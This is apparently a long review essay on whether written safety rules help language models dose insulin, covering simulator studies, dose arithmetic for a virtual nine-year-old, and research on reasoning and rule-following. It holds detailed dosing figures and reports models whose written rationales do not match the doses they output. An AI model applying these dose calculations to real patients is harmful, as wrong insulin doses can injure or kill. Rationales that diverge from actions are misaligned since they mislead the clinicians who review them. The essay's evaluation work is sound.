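The poor results can't be attributed to the meal guesses alone, because the instruction combined guessing meals with calculating doses. A model might have guessed correctly that a child had eaten and then calculated the dose from a badly wrong correction factor. Luo and Zhu conclude that future work needs to look beyond prompt engineering. It would be worth first trying a prompt that gives the patient's daily insulin total, which the simulator supplies and a real patient's clinician would usually know. The case studies suggest that guessing this total caused much of the trouble.

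### A child at 164 mg/dL

The paper prints one reply from the 7B model and one from the 72B model at each of two moments in the treatment of the nine-year-old from the stacking example. Both models were given the expert rules and the meal instruction each time. These four replies illustrate errors but are too few to show how common the errors are.

At 05:00, with glucose at 164 mg/dL and no meal recorded, Qwen2.5-7B assumed a target of 80 mg/dL and a correction factor of 0.5 units per 100 mg/dL. It calculated a dose of over 30 units, nearly two days' insulin for this child. It converted this to a rate of over 130 U/h, but its final answer was 5 U/h.

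The dangerous number came from the model's arithmetic rather than its correction factor. Luo and Zhu call the factor implausible, and it is written in an unusual way, but it means that one unit lowers glucose by 200 mg/dL, which is a cautious estimate. Used correctly, it gives (164 − 80) × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.42 units, or 1.7 U/h for one step.

The final step, from 130 to 5, is stranger. Luo and Zhu describe the model as clipping its result, but the highest permitted rate is 9 U/h, so clipping would have given 9. The caution about high doses may have lowered the number, or the model may have chosen a rate that looked normal for the task, but one reply isn't enough to tell which.

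Qwen2.5-72B's reply, the one in the stacking example, was much more sensible, with a correction of 1.1 units and an answer of 4 U/h. Over 15 minutes, that rate delivers 1 unit, while the smaller model's 5 U/h delivers 1.25. The doses are close even though the smaller model's calculation implied nearly thirty times as much as the larger one's.

### Was the "optimal" dose right?

Luo and Zhu compare both answers with an "optimal" correction of 2.36 units and conclude that the 72B model gave too little insulin. They use a correction factor of 25 mg/dL per unit, which implies a target of 105 mg/dL, since (164 − 105) ÷ 25 = 2.36. No model could have given this dose in one step, because it would require a rate of 9.44 U/h.

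The bigger problem is that the correction factor is unsuitable for this child. The 1800 rule, a common way to estimate the factor, divides 1,800 by the units of insulin a person needs per day. This child needs 17.47 units, so the rule gives a factor of 103 mg/dL per unit and a correction of 0.57 units instead of 2.36.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), an earlier study on the same simulator, lists these values for all 30 virtual patients. Like the child in the case study, the first child listed is nine years old and needs 17.47 units of insulin a day. The 1800 rule gives this child a correction factor of 103.02. The lowest factor listed is 26.35, for an adult who needs 68 units a day. With a factor of 25, the nine-year-old would respond less to a unit of insulin than any of the adults.

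The methods in other simulator studies would give this child similar or smaller corrections. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) divides 1,700 by the total daily insulin, which gives a correction factor of 97 mg/dL per unit and a dose of 0.61 units. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) uses the factors from the 2020 list but aims for 144 mg/dL, so its formula gives only 0.19 units. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020), the simulator's built-in controller adds a correction only when the patient eats, so at 05:00 it would supply only the background insulin.

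The source of the 25 is unclear. SimGlucose ships with its own correction factors. *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls these values good, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* replaced them because values from the 1800 rule worked better. Luo and Zhu may also have confused the correction factor with the carbohydrate ratio. For this child, that ratio is 28.6 grams per unit in the 2020 list and 25.8 by the formula in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*.

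The table shows the child's eventual glucose level after each dose, assuming one unit lowers it by 103 mg/dL and nothing else affects it.

| Dose | Units | Expected fall (mg/dL) | Glucose afterwards (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by the 1800 rule | 0.57 | 59 | 105 |
| 72B model, 4 U/h | 1.00 | 103 | 61 |
| 7B model, 5 U/h | 1.25 | 129 | 35 |
| Luo and Zhu's "optimal" dose | 2.36 | 243 | Below zero |

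As in the stacking example, the real falls would be smaller. The model's rate also has to cover the child's background need, which a correction formula leaves out. But the child's total average need, including meals, is only 0.18 units per 15 minutes. Adding that to the correction gives 0.75 units, which is still less than the 72B model's dose.

The 1800 rule is an approximation, and a person's sensitivity to insulin varies over the day. Still, with a target of 105 mg/dL, one unit would be too little only if the true correction factor were below 59. Luo and Zhu could settle this by running the simulator with and without one extra unit and comparing the glucose curves.

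If the true factor is anywhere near 103, the 72B model gave the child nearly twice the right correction, not too little. Luo and Zhu attribute the supposed underdosing to the model's caution when it is uncertain. But they also list aggressive dosing in early or ambiguous states among the typical failures of step-by-step reasoning, and the 72B model's first dose appears to be an example. The higher factor also makes repeated doses more dangerous. Four steps at 4 U/h, as in the earlier stacking example, would be enough to lower glucose by about 400 mg/dL.

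### The same child at step 7

By step 7 the child had received insulin at rates between 0 and 9 U/h, and glucose was within the safe range. The 7B model proposed 2.84 U/h, and the 72B model raised the rate from 2.5 to 3.0 U/h. The two models made quite different errors in calculating these rates.

The 7B model used a circular formula that included the target glucose and estimated the child's daily insulin need at 99.6 units, nearly six times the real figure. It then derived a correction factor of 0.83 mg/dL per unit, although the 1800 rule gives 18 even with that inflated estimate. Using 0.83, it calculated a correction of 3.34 units, which corresponds to a gap of less than 3 mg/dL between the child's glucose and the target, well within the error of a glucose sensor.

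Next, the model subtracted 0.5 U/h for the meal from its dose of 3.34 units and answered 2.84 U/h, confusing a dose with a rate. Delivering 3.34 units in one step would take about 13.4 U/h, so the confusion cut the dose to about a fifth. The answer looks moderate only because this error happened to cancel most of an earlier one. The meal adjustment also has the wrong sign if food was still raising the child's glucose.

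The 72B model did better. It estimated a daily need of 22.5 units and a correction factor of about 80 mg/dL per unit, which matches the 1800 rule and is much closer to 103 than Luo and Zhu's own 25. But at step 0 the same model had used 50 for the same child. With a factor of 80, that first calculation would have led to about 2.7 U/h instead of 4.39. The factor can change between steps because each step is a new request that doesn't include the model's earlier assumptions.

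At step 7 the model also recognised that glucose had come down after the meal. Its estimate of the patient was reasonable, but it still made the unreasonable decision to raise the rate.

Neither model worked out how much insulin was still active, even though the expert-rule prompt instructed both models to consider accumulated insulin and they could have used step-by-step reasoning to do so.

### Does the written reasoning determine the dose?

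Without step-by-step reasoning, the model goes straight from the state s and the prompt p to a dose a. With it, the model first writes a text z and then chooses the dose:

π(a | s, p) = Σ q(z | s, p) × π(a | s, p, z), summed over every possible text z

Here q is the probability that the model writes z, and the last term is the probability that it then picks dose a. A rule in p can change what the model writes, which dose it picks after writing a given z, or both.

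The models' written replies in Luo and Zhu's paper contain many arithmetic errors, but these errors don't explain the doses very well. If the 7B model had acted on its arithmetic at step 0, it would have answered 9 U/h, the highest rate allowed. At step 7, the 72B model's numbers were consistent, but it still gave more insulin than the situation called for. A calculator would have corrected the 7B model's sums, but it would not have made the 72B model subtract the insulin already given.

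The 7B model's answer of 5 U/h suggests that the content of the written reasoning sometimes has little effect on the final number. Reasoning might still raise doses in such cases, because after several paragraphs about how large a correction should be, a positive dose may be a more likely continuation than zero, regardless of the calculated result. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it by changing the calculated dose in the written reasoning, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the answer changes too.

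Doctors should be wary of using a model's rationale to review its decisions, although Luo and Zhu mention human-readable rationales as one attraction of language models. In the 7B model's first reply, the rationale supports a lethal dose, but the answer is an ordinary one. A doctor who approved or rejected the dose based on the rationale would be judging a number the pump never received.

### Does reasoning distract models from instructions?

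The models may also pay less attention to the rules as they write. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested this on instructions unrelated to medicine, running 15 models at temperature 0 with and without a request to reason step by step. They used two tests, IFEval and ComplexBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple requirements that code can check, such as writing at least 400 words. ComplexBench has 1,150 prompts that combine several requirements, some of which depend on others.

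Reasoning lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in every model on ComplexBench. The team read the replies and found that reasoning helped with some formats and with unusual wording requirements. But models that reasoned often focused on the answer's content and violated a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

The table shows the percentage of IFEval requirements that each model met, for six of the models. In the last column, the models reviewed their reasoning and draft answers before replying.

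| Model | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |

The Qwen2.5-7B result fits the insulin experiment, but the Llama results do not. All four Llama models in the study lost 8 to 16 points with reasoning, more than Qwen2.5-7B did, yet in the insulin experiment reasoning generally helped Llama 3. If neglected instructions were the main reason for bad doses, reasoning should have hurt Llama 3 at least as much as Qwen2.5. Either the dosing rules affected the score less than expected, or reasoning helped Llama 3 in some other way that outweighed the loss.

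Li, Yu and colleagues also measured attention, the internal weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word when it writes a new one. They used another model to mark the words of each requirement in the prompt, then added up the weights on those words while the first model wrote its answer. The weights were lower after step-by-step reasoning, across different models and layers. This supports the idea that reasoning distracts the model from the requirements, but it does not establish a cause. A model can break a rule while giving it a lot of weight, and some drop is to be expected because reasoning adds more text to draw on.

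Models trained specifically to reason tend to follow instructions less well when their reasoning is longer. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 such models 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each problem came with one to three extra requirements, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 50.71% of the problems, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so on 43.81%. Limiting the reasoning length improved compliance but made the mathematics worse. Fu and colleagues think compliance probably falls because long reasoning puts more text between the instructions and the final answer.

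Qwen3-14B also solved fewer problems with the requirements (64%) than without them (71%). If something similar happens in dosing, a long list of safety rules could make the dose calculation less accurate, even in a model that follows every rule.

A ban on commas has nothing to do with solving an equation, so a model can easily fail to follow it while working through the mathematics. But insulin on board is part of the dose calculation, and a model that reasons properly about the dose should account for it even without a rule. The results on simple requirements therefore probably apply better to a general caution about high doses, which is separate from the calculation, than to the rule about insulin on board.

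These losses may also be smaller in newer models. On IFEval, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points with reasoning, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost less than half a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also lost less than a point on each test when using its built-in reasoning mode. On ComplexBench, however, the newer model lost more with step-by-step prompting (2.8 points) than the older one (1.5). Current models are much more capable than any in these two studies, so the exact figures are little help in predicting their behavior.

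The results with review are more encouraging. Four of the six models in the table did better when they reviewed their drafts than with no reasoning, although Llama 3 8B was still 10 points worse. Qwen2.5-7B, whose insulin doses got worse with reasoning, met 74.3% of the IFEval requirements with review, about 11 points more than without reasoning. Luo and Zhu's models had to give their final dose in a single pass. An equivalent review for insulin would have the model propose a rate, check it against each expert rule in turn, and then confirm or change it.

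## How cautious are current models when no rule is written for them?

A written rule can improve only the decisions that a model would otherwise get wrong. If a model already accounts for insulin given earlier, an instruction to do so is redundant. Luo and Zhu's models date from 2024, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how much a rule could help current models. Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models, one on advice about a child's high glucose and the other on running a simulated insulin pump.

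### A parent asks about a high reading

Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, wrote 120 questions in which a caregiver gives a child's current glucose and asks what to do right away. The questions combine six glucose values, from 250 to 400 mg/dL, with 20 descriptions of children aged 2 to 17 with type 1 diabetes. They leave out when the child last had insulin, although the right answer depends on it. A child who had a full correction dose an hour ago may need little or no more insulin.

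Healey and colleagues counted a reply as a potential safety failure if it recommended an immediate correction dose without adequately warning that earlier insulin might still be working. A warning about only the new dose, such as not to repeat it too soon, did not count as adequate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified the replies. A human annotator checked 200 of them and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect).

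The failure rate ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. Claude's chat interface failed on 58% of questions. Healey and colleagues gave the two chat interfaces only 50 questions each. Chat products also usually come with a system prompt from the company, so the gap between the two Claude figures may come as much from the product as from the model.

Leaving out the warning is dangerous when a parent gives the correction dose by hand soon after another dose and doesn't think of the overlap. These rates don't measure how often harm would occur, because a correction is normal treatment if the child has had no recent insulin, and many pumps subtract active insulin automatically. Still, overlap is the best-known hazard of correction doses, and even the best model failed to mention it about a third of the time.

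### One added sentence

The team also tested each question with an extra sentence about the timing of insulin or meals, or about the type of treatment. When the question included a recent bolus or meal, failures became very rare in all four models tested through APIs, and these models were less likely to recommend a dose at all. When the question described a child on a basal-bolus regimen, adequate warnings became more common and the failure rate was at most 38.3% in all four.

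The extra sentences describe the child and give no dosing instructions. So the models could already take earlier insulin into account, but often didn't mention it unless something in the question pointed to it. A rule in the system prompt could plausibly help, for example by telling the model to ask about insulin taken in the last few hours before it recommends any. Healey and colleagues recommend that patient-facing systems verify recent insulin first, but they did not test such an instruction.

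By contrast, a model that controls a pump always receives the insulin history, so a rule about accumulated insulin is a reminder to use a fact it already has. In Luo and Zhu's case study, both models had the history and the reminder and still ignored the active insulin. Perhaps a statement like "she had a bolus an hour ago" is easier for a model to use than a list of sixteen past rates.

The models may instead have failed to account for active insulin at all, and any mention of a bolus may have made them less likely to recommend another. A question that mentions a bolus from twelve hours ago would help distinguish these explanations. That insulin has stopped working, so a model that accounts for timing should still recommend the correction.

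The failure rate also doesn't measure excessive caution, because it falls whenever a model withholds insulin, even from a child who needs it. A child whose blood glucose is 400 mg/dL and who recently ate may urgently need more insulin, since a severe shortage of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

### Three days in control of a pump

DiabAgent, the test by Li and colleagues, measures errors in both directions. It has 212 tasks, each lasting three simulated days, built from 32 scenarios such as cancelled meals, exercise, illness, inaccurate sensors and leaking pumps. The model makes a decision every hour. It receives sensor readings, delivery records and estimates of active insulin, but no reports of meals. Li and colleagues compare the models with OpenAPS, an open-source dosing algorithm run every 15 minutes.

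The overall score combines three subscores, each from 0 to 100:

score = 0.50 × T + 0.35 × H + 0.15 × V

T is the percentage of time between 72 and 144 mg/dL. H starts at 100 and falls to zero once glucose is below 70 for 15% of the time. V is higher when glucose varies less.

Each percentage point of time below 70 lowers the score by about 2.3 points through H, while each percentage point in the band adds half a point. Ignoring variability, a minute below 70 is worthwhile only if it gains almost five minutes in the band. Keeping glucose high also scores poorly. A patient held at a steady 180 mg/dL gets 50 points, compared with 97% on Luo and Zhu's return. H counts a minute at 40 the same as a minute at 69, although the first is far more dangerous.

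The last column of this table converts H back into time. It slightly understates the lows if glucose was below 70 for more than 15% of any task.

| Controller | Overall score | Time in 72–144 mg/dL (%) | Hypoglycaemia subscore (H) | Minutes below 70 in three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 | 18 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 | 18 |
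| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 22 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 | 21 |
| OpenAPS | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 | 23 |
| Standard dose calculator | 61.2 | 33.8 | 94.5 | 35 |

All five models had slightly less time below 70 than OpenAPS. Only Claude Opus 5.5 beat OpenAPS's overall score, but OpenAPS had the advantage of deciding four times as often. When Li and colleagues ran it hourly, it scored 63.2, lower than all five models.

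The lower-scoring models lost most of their points to high glucose. GLM 5.3 Flash was outside the band 59% of the time, nearly always above it. Some of this is unavoidable when nobody reports meals, and the common band would count glucose between 144 and 180 as in range. Because these models seldom overdosed, a general caution about high doses would prevent few errors and could make high glucose more frequent.

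### How much caution was already in the prompt

DiabAgent's prompt gives the scoring objective, the patient's therapy settings, the device limits and the available information. It also includes an instruction to prefer a glucose level of 5 to 6 mmol/L (90 to 108 mg/dL) when that is "safely achievable". As Li and colleagues describe it, the prompt has no list of clinical rules like the one in Luo and Zhu's expert-rule prompt.

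The prompt still contains some caution. The objective includes a penalty for low glucose, and the word "safely" qualifies the preference for a lower target. The software also supplies an estimate of active insulin, so the model doesn't have to work it out, and the simulated pump rejects doses above its limits. The results therefore show how models behave with good information and a little cautionary wording.

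Li and colleagues ran ablations in which they varied the delivery device, the time between decisions, the information about events and the model's notes on the patient to see what each contributed. They did not remove the word "safely" or the penalty for lows, so the effect of either is unknown. Sarkar's controller is even less useful as a baseline because it has fixed safety code.

The ablation on notes comes closest to a test of written rules. Across six simulated patients over seven days, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.1 when the software deleted its notes every night and 74.4 when the software kept them. It scored 78.7 when it also reviewed each day and wrote a plan for the next. In effect, the model was writing rules for each patient based on that patient's earlier days. No patient had a low in any condition, so the gain came mainly from more time in range, not from extra caution. Each condition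 had only one run per patient.

### Caution that no rule asked for

Li and colleagues describe three tasks in detail, all with Claude Opus 5.5. They chose these tasks as illustrations, so the cases don't show typical performance. In two of them, though, the model behaved carefully in ways that a simple threshold rule would not have produced.

In one scenario, a nine-year-old girl misses breakfast after a meal bolus and then exercises, while her sensor reads too high. On the first morning, the model checked the sensor against a blood glucose meter, which read 50 mg/dL when the sensor read about 94. The model then gave her 12 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate. The next morning, with the sensor near 91, the model referred back to the error and checked again, and the meter read 51. On the third morning, it cut her background insulin to 20% before her glucose began to fall. Over the three days,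 her glucose was below 70 for 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% under OpenAPS.

Neither sensor reading would have triggered a rule to stop insulin below 70 mg/dL or the 90 mg/dL cut-off that Lops and colleagues wrote into code. The model protected the girl by treating the sensor as unreliable.

In the other, a woman skips two meals and exercises for long periods without reporting it. Her glucose kept falling although little insulin was active, and the model suggested unreported exercise as a possible cause. It gave carbohydrate and reduced her background insulin. Later it limited a correction to 0.7 units because an earlier one had caused a steep fall. She spent 2.6% of the time below 70, compared with 6.1% under OpenAPS.

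The third case, the leaking infusion site described earlier, went much worse. The leak let only 15% of the insulin through. The model replaced the infusion set after almost 13 hours, which restored full delivery. But when the leak returned on the second and third days, the model did not replace the set again. It kept requesting boluses, including one of 2.5 units when the sensor was already at the top of its display range. Glucose was in the band 10.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS.

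The hypoglycaemia subscore for this case is a perfect 100. A cautious rule about large doses might have reduced the boluses, but so little insulin was arriving that smaller doses would have left glucose even higher. An instruction to suspect the pump when repeated corrections have little effect would have been more useful. The model had already made this inference once, so the instruction would mainly have served as a reminder.

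### Understanding a fact or repeating it

Li and colleagues tested how much information about events matters in two scenarios, again with Claude Opus 5.5 deciding every hour. In a leakage scenario, the model scored 55.2 with device data alone, 60.1 with meal reports added, and 98.4 with free-text descriptions of events added as well. In an exercise scenario, the corresponding scores were 82.1, 96.3 and 97.9. The added information raised the score by 43.2 points in the leakage scenario and 15.7 in the exercise scenario. With device data alone, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours raised it by only 10.5 and 3.7 points, respectively.

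These are single runs, but the leakage gain is far too large to ignore. As in the study by Healey and colleagues, the model seemed able to choose the right action once it had information about what was happening. A developer who can supply a missing fact should probably do that before writing another rule.

Some gains of this kind may come from models repeating typical settings instead of fitting them to the user's data. In Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding*, the independent researcher Tim Street gave five models from 2025 and 2026 a week of real data from each of three pump users and asked for suitable settings. The users' own correction factors ranged from 45 to 163 mg/dL per unit, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended 49 to 51 for all three. When Street asked two models for typical settings without giving them any data, they answered about 50 to 60.

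He then told the models the users' current settings, and the recommendations moved much closer to them. For example, the recommended duration of insulin action went from 4 or 5 hours to the 9 or 10 that the users had set. Two users don't log meals, so their data could not support any carbohydrate ratio, yet the models recommended one close to whatever they had been told. Diabettech calls this "anchor substitution", meaning that the model replaces a textbook value with the one in the prompt.

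So a model's default is more cautious for some people than for others. A correction factor of 50 is close to right for the user whose factor was 45. For the most sensitive user, whose factor was 91 to 163, it would make each correction roughly two to three times as large as it should be. Qwen2.5-72B also started from 50 for the nine-year-old in Luo and Zhu's case study, although the 1800 rule gives 103. Both values of 50 may come from the same textbook default, which is riskiest for people who need little insulin, as many children do.

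DiabAgent's prompt includes the patient's therapy settings, which gives the model a better starting point and may explain part of its low rate of hypoglycaemia. Copying a setting does little harm if it is correct, but a model that only copies from its prompt would also copy one that is out of date.

### The same model on another run

Street's later test, Diabettech's *The world's first digital endo*, shows how much a model's caution can vary between runs. He gave eleven models the same two weeks of his pump data, using a commercial app's four fixed prompts in up to fifty separate conversations per model. The settings included a 25-unit limit on total active insulin.

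Gemini 3.6 Flash lowered this limit in 49 of 50 conversations, most often to 7 units, with values ranging from 4 to 15. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models never changed it. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the correction factor in 20 of 48 conversations, from 56 to values between 30 and 180. A factor of 30 would nearly double every correction, and a factor of 180 would cut it by about two thirds.

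Gemini's caution came partly from a mistake. The app's data left out background insulin, so Street appeared to use about 20 units a day but actually used about 36. In 49 of the 50 conversations, Gemini took the lower figure as his daily total. Claude Opus 5 added the missing insulin to the total in all eleven of its accepted conversations. A reviewer who saw only Gemini's lower limits might have considered it the safer model.

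With this much variation, a difference between one run with a rule and one run without it could easily be due to chance rather than the rule.

### Studies that add written guidance

None of the 2026 insulin studies discussed here adds or removes safety rules while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Three studies of other drugs come closer to doing so.

Too much potassium can stop a patient's heart. *Don't stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint on potassium, reports a test of GPT-5-chat on 20 hospital cases, three times each, with and without dosing principles from a panel of clinicians. The principles reduced errors from 165 to 104 and raised average accuracy from 45% to 65%, but dosing questions remained among those with the most errors.

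The improvement is large, but the test measures agreement with answers from the same clinician panel that wrote the principles. Outside clinicians agreed with the guideline's recommended management in only 66.8% of the cases they evaluated. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning this panel's preferences, much as Luo and Zhu's expert-rule prompt described how the simulation would score the models.

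In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had models choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) using records from 725 intensive-care stays. The models could first query a simulator that predicted the patient's response. In one condition, the models also received a short summary of sepsis guidelines.

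Wu and colleagues counted it as extreme underdosing when a patient with very low blood pressure got no vasopressor and little or no fluid, and as extreme overdosing when a patient with high blood pressure got a high vasopressor dose. The table shows the results in per cent, first without the guidelines and then with them.

| Who chose the dose | Guideline adherence | Extreme underdosing | Extreme overdosing |
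|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.05 → 94.00 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 2.87 → 1.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.62 → 95.16 | 1.90 → 0.78 | 2.60 → 1.16 |
| o3 | 92.08 → 96.91 | 0.64 → 0.09 | 1.72 → 0.24 |
| Doctors in the records | 94.76 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The guideline summary recommends starting treatment immediately, giving a minimum amount of fluid within three hours, aiming for a mean blood pressure of 65 mmHg rather than higher, and starting vasopressors if pressure stays below 65 after fluid. It contains no general warning about high doses, but extreme overdosing fell in all three models. A clear target seems to have discouraged excessive doses without leading to more underdosing, which is better than one would expect from simply telling a model to give less.

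Safer doses did not always come with better predicted outcomes. Of the three models, only o3 improved on all three of the study's estimates of how well its treatment would work. Wu and colleagues tested the guidelines only in models that could use the simulator, so it is unclear whether the guidelines would have helped as much without it. With neither guidelines nor simulator, six models overdosed in 0.41% to 2.58% of decisions, roughly two to fourteen times as often as the doctors.

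In *Beyond Binary Audits*, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) found that the benefit of guidelines can depend on the answer options. They asked models how much opioid painkiller to prescribe after surgery, using ten cases with eight patient identities each. An expert had marked the low dose, one week's supply, as correct in every case. The models chose either between one week and four weeks, or from a list that also included two weeks and "none of the above".

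Without guidelines, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5% when the number of dose options rose from two to four for the same patients, and GPT-5.4's fell from 86% to 59%. Part of the drop could reflect refusals rather than larger doses, because Roy and colleagues counted "none of the above" as wrong.

With passages from pain-management guidelines added to the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 95% when it had two options and rose from 67.5% to 98.8% when it had four. The model made no errors on the two-option version without the guidelines, so a developer who tested only that version would have concluded that the guidelines were useless or even slightly harmful.

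## Can models apply a numerical rule correctly every time?

In the opioid study, GPT-4.1-mini chose the wrong amount in about one case in eighty even with the guideline passages in its prompt. That error rate is low for a single decision, but an insulin controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 64 decisions in 16 hours. At the same error rate, it would choose at least one wrong dose in more than half of those 16-hour periods.

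A model can also break a rule that it can still restate. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested recall and compliance separately. A user gave the model a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then moved on to other requests. The researchers then made two copies of the conversation, asking the model to restate the rule in one and giving it the next task in the other. Seven models from 2026 broke the rule 79 times in total, and in 70 of those cases the model could still restate it.

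So a test has to check what a model does, not just ask it whether it should give insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Preferably, the test uses a rule that allows only one right answer in each situation.

### A thermostat with a written rule table

*Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind on a simulated room. At each step, a language model chooses one of five actions: strong cooling (−2Q), cooling (−Q), off (0), heating (+Q) or strong heating (+2Q). A table of rules determines the right action, and rules higher in the table take priority.

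| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Temperature at or above the upper safety limit | −2Q |
| 1. Safety | Temperature at or below the lower safety limit | +2Q |
| 2. Target band | Temperature above the band | −Q |
| 2. Target band | Temperature below the band | +Q |
| 3. Persistence | Temperature inside the band, last action was heating | +Q |
| 3. Persistence | Temperature inside the band, last action was cooling | −Q |
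| Default | Anything else | 0 |

Suppose the target is 25°C with a band from 23 to 27, and the safety limits are an invented 10 and 40. The room is at 26°C and the last action was −Q (cooling). The safety rules don't apply because 26 is between 10 and 40, and the target-band rules don't apply because 26 is inside the band. The answer is −Q because the last action was cooling.

A model that checked only that 26 is in range would switch the cooling off. Wang and colleagues penalised this mistake when they trained their own model.

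Under the thermostat rule, as with insulin on board, the right action depends on both the current reading and what the controller did earlier. The thermostat rule needs only the direction of the last action, while Luo and Zhu's models had to add up the remaining effect of sixteen past insulin rates.

Even this short table is ambiguous. At 24°C after cooling, it seems to require more cooling, since 24 is inside the band. But the paper's text says persistence lasts until the room reaches its setpoint, which would mean switching off at 25. A programmer has to choose one interpretation before the code will run, while a model that rereads the rule at every step could choose differently each time.

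### How often the models followed the table

The published rates don't measure how often the model chose the right action on its first attempt. Each time the model proposed an action, code calculated the right one and compared the two. If they differed, a second language model wrote a hint about what the first had overlooked, and the first tried again. After a fixed number of failures, the code applied the right action itself.

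Every wrong first attempt leads to at least one hint, so the number of wrong first attempts can't exceed the number of hints. If a model needed 0.09 hints per decision, at most 9% of its first attempts were wrong. The last column of the table uses this limit. All three models made 1,500 decisions.

| Model | Agreement with the rule, with hints | Hints per decision | Possible range for first attempts |
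|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0.09 | 91–98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 0.16 | 84–93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the rule | 96.7% | 0.38 | 62–96.7% |

The small Qwen model had been trained on the task, with a reward whenever its action matched the table. On another test, it agreed with the rule in 91.5% of 15,000 decisions. Without this training, the same model agreed with it in 39.5% of 2,000 decisions, also with hints. That may be no better than chance, because random guessing among the five actions would be right 36% of the time with two attempts and 49% with three.

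Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for how such errors add up. If a model is right with probability p at each step, and errors are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete with success probability s is therefore

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 98.5% accuracy per decision, DeepSeek-V3 would have an even chance of making about 45 decisions in a row without an error, which is 11 hours of insulin control. GPT-4o would have the same chance of making about 10, or two and a half hours. To have a 99% chance of getting all 64 decisions right, a model could make only about one error in 6,400. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, and newer models are probably more accurate on a table this simple, but a test with 1,500 decisions is too small to show an error rate of one in 6,400.

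Not every error does harm. In another test, Wang and colleagues changed the label Q to F in the names of the actions but kept the rule the same. Their trained model's agreement with the rule was only 74.1%, but the room stayed in the target range 95% of the time. They conclude that many of the model's wrong actions still worked.

This is plausible for a room. With the study's settings, a room at 26°C cools on its own when it is 22°C outside, so switching the cooling off too early only slows the drop in temperature. But the control loop, as described, always ends by applying the correct action. If that safeguard was on during the test, the room would have stayed in range however bad the model's proposals were. Insulin errors are also harder to correct, because nothing removes an excess dose, whereas a heater can undo too much cooling at the next step.

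Rules that combine conditions may be harder still. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test in which models had to put a patient note in a certain category if it contained a code word. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed such rules 85 to 96% of the time overall. But when the rule required two code words together, Qwen3.5-4B followed it 34% of the time in one type of decision and 96% in another. Many dosing rules also combine conditions, such as the advice to correct high glucose only if more than three hours have passed since the last dose.

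### A model and a program follow the same guideline

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, compared having a language model follow clinical guidelines with having ordinary code follow them. In their system, MedDEx, the model fills in a fixed list of facts from the patient's record. Code then follows the guideline to a branch, and the model writes the answer within that branch. In the other methods, the model follows the guideline itself. The decisions are all text, such as a choice of treatment, rather than doses that change from step to step.

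The table shows scores out of 100 for three of the methods. MEGA-CDP measures how well the model's conclusion agrees with the guideline's, and MedGUIDE is a multiple-choice test.

| Method | MEGA-CDP, Qwen3-8B | MEGA-CDP, Llama-3.1-8B | MedGUIDE, Qwen3-8B | MedGUIDE, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 83.2 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Model with guideline retrieval | 76.0 | 67.4 | 51.7 | 54.8 |
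| Code follows the guideline | 96.3 | 92.2 | 69.7 | 69.3 |

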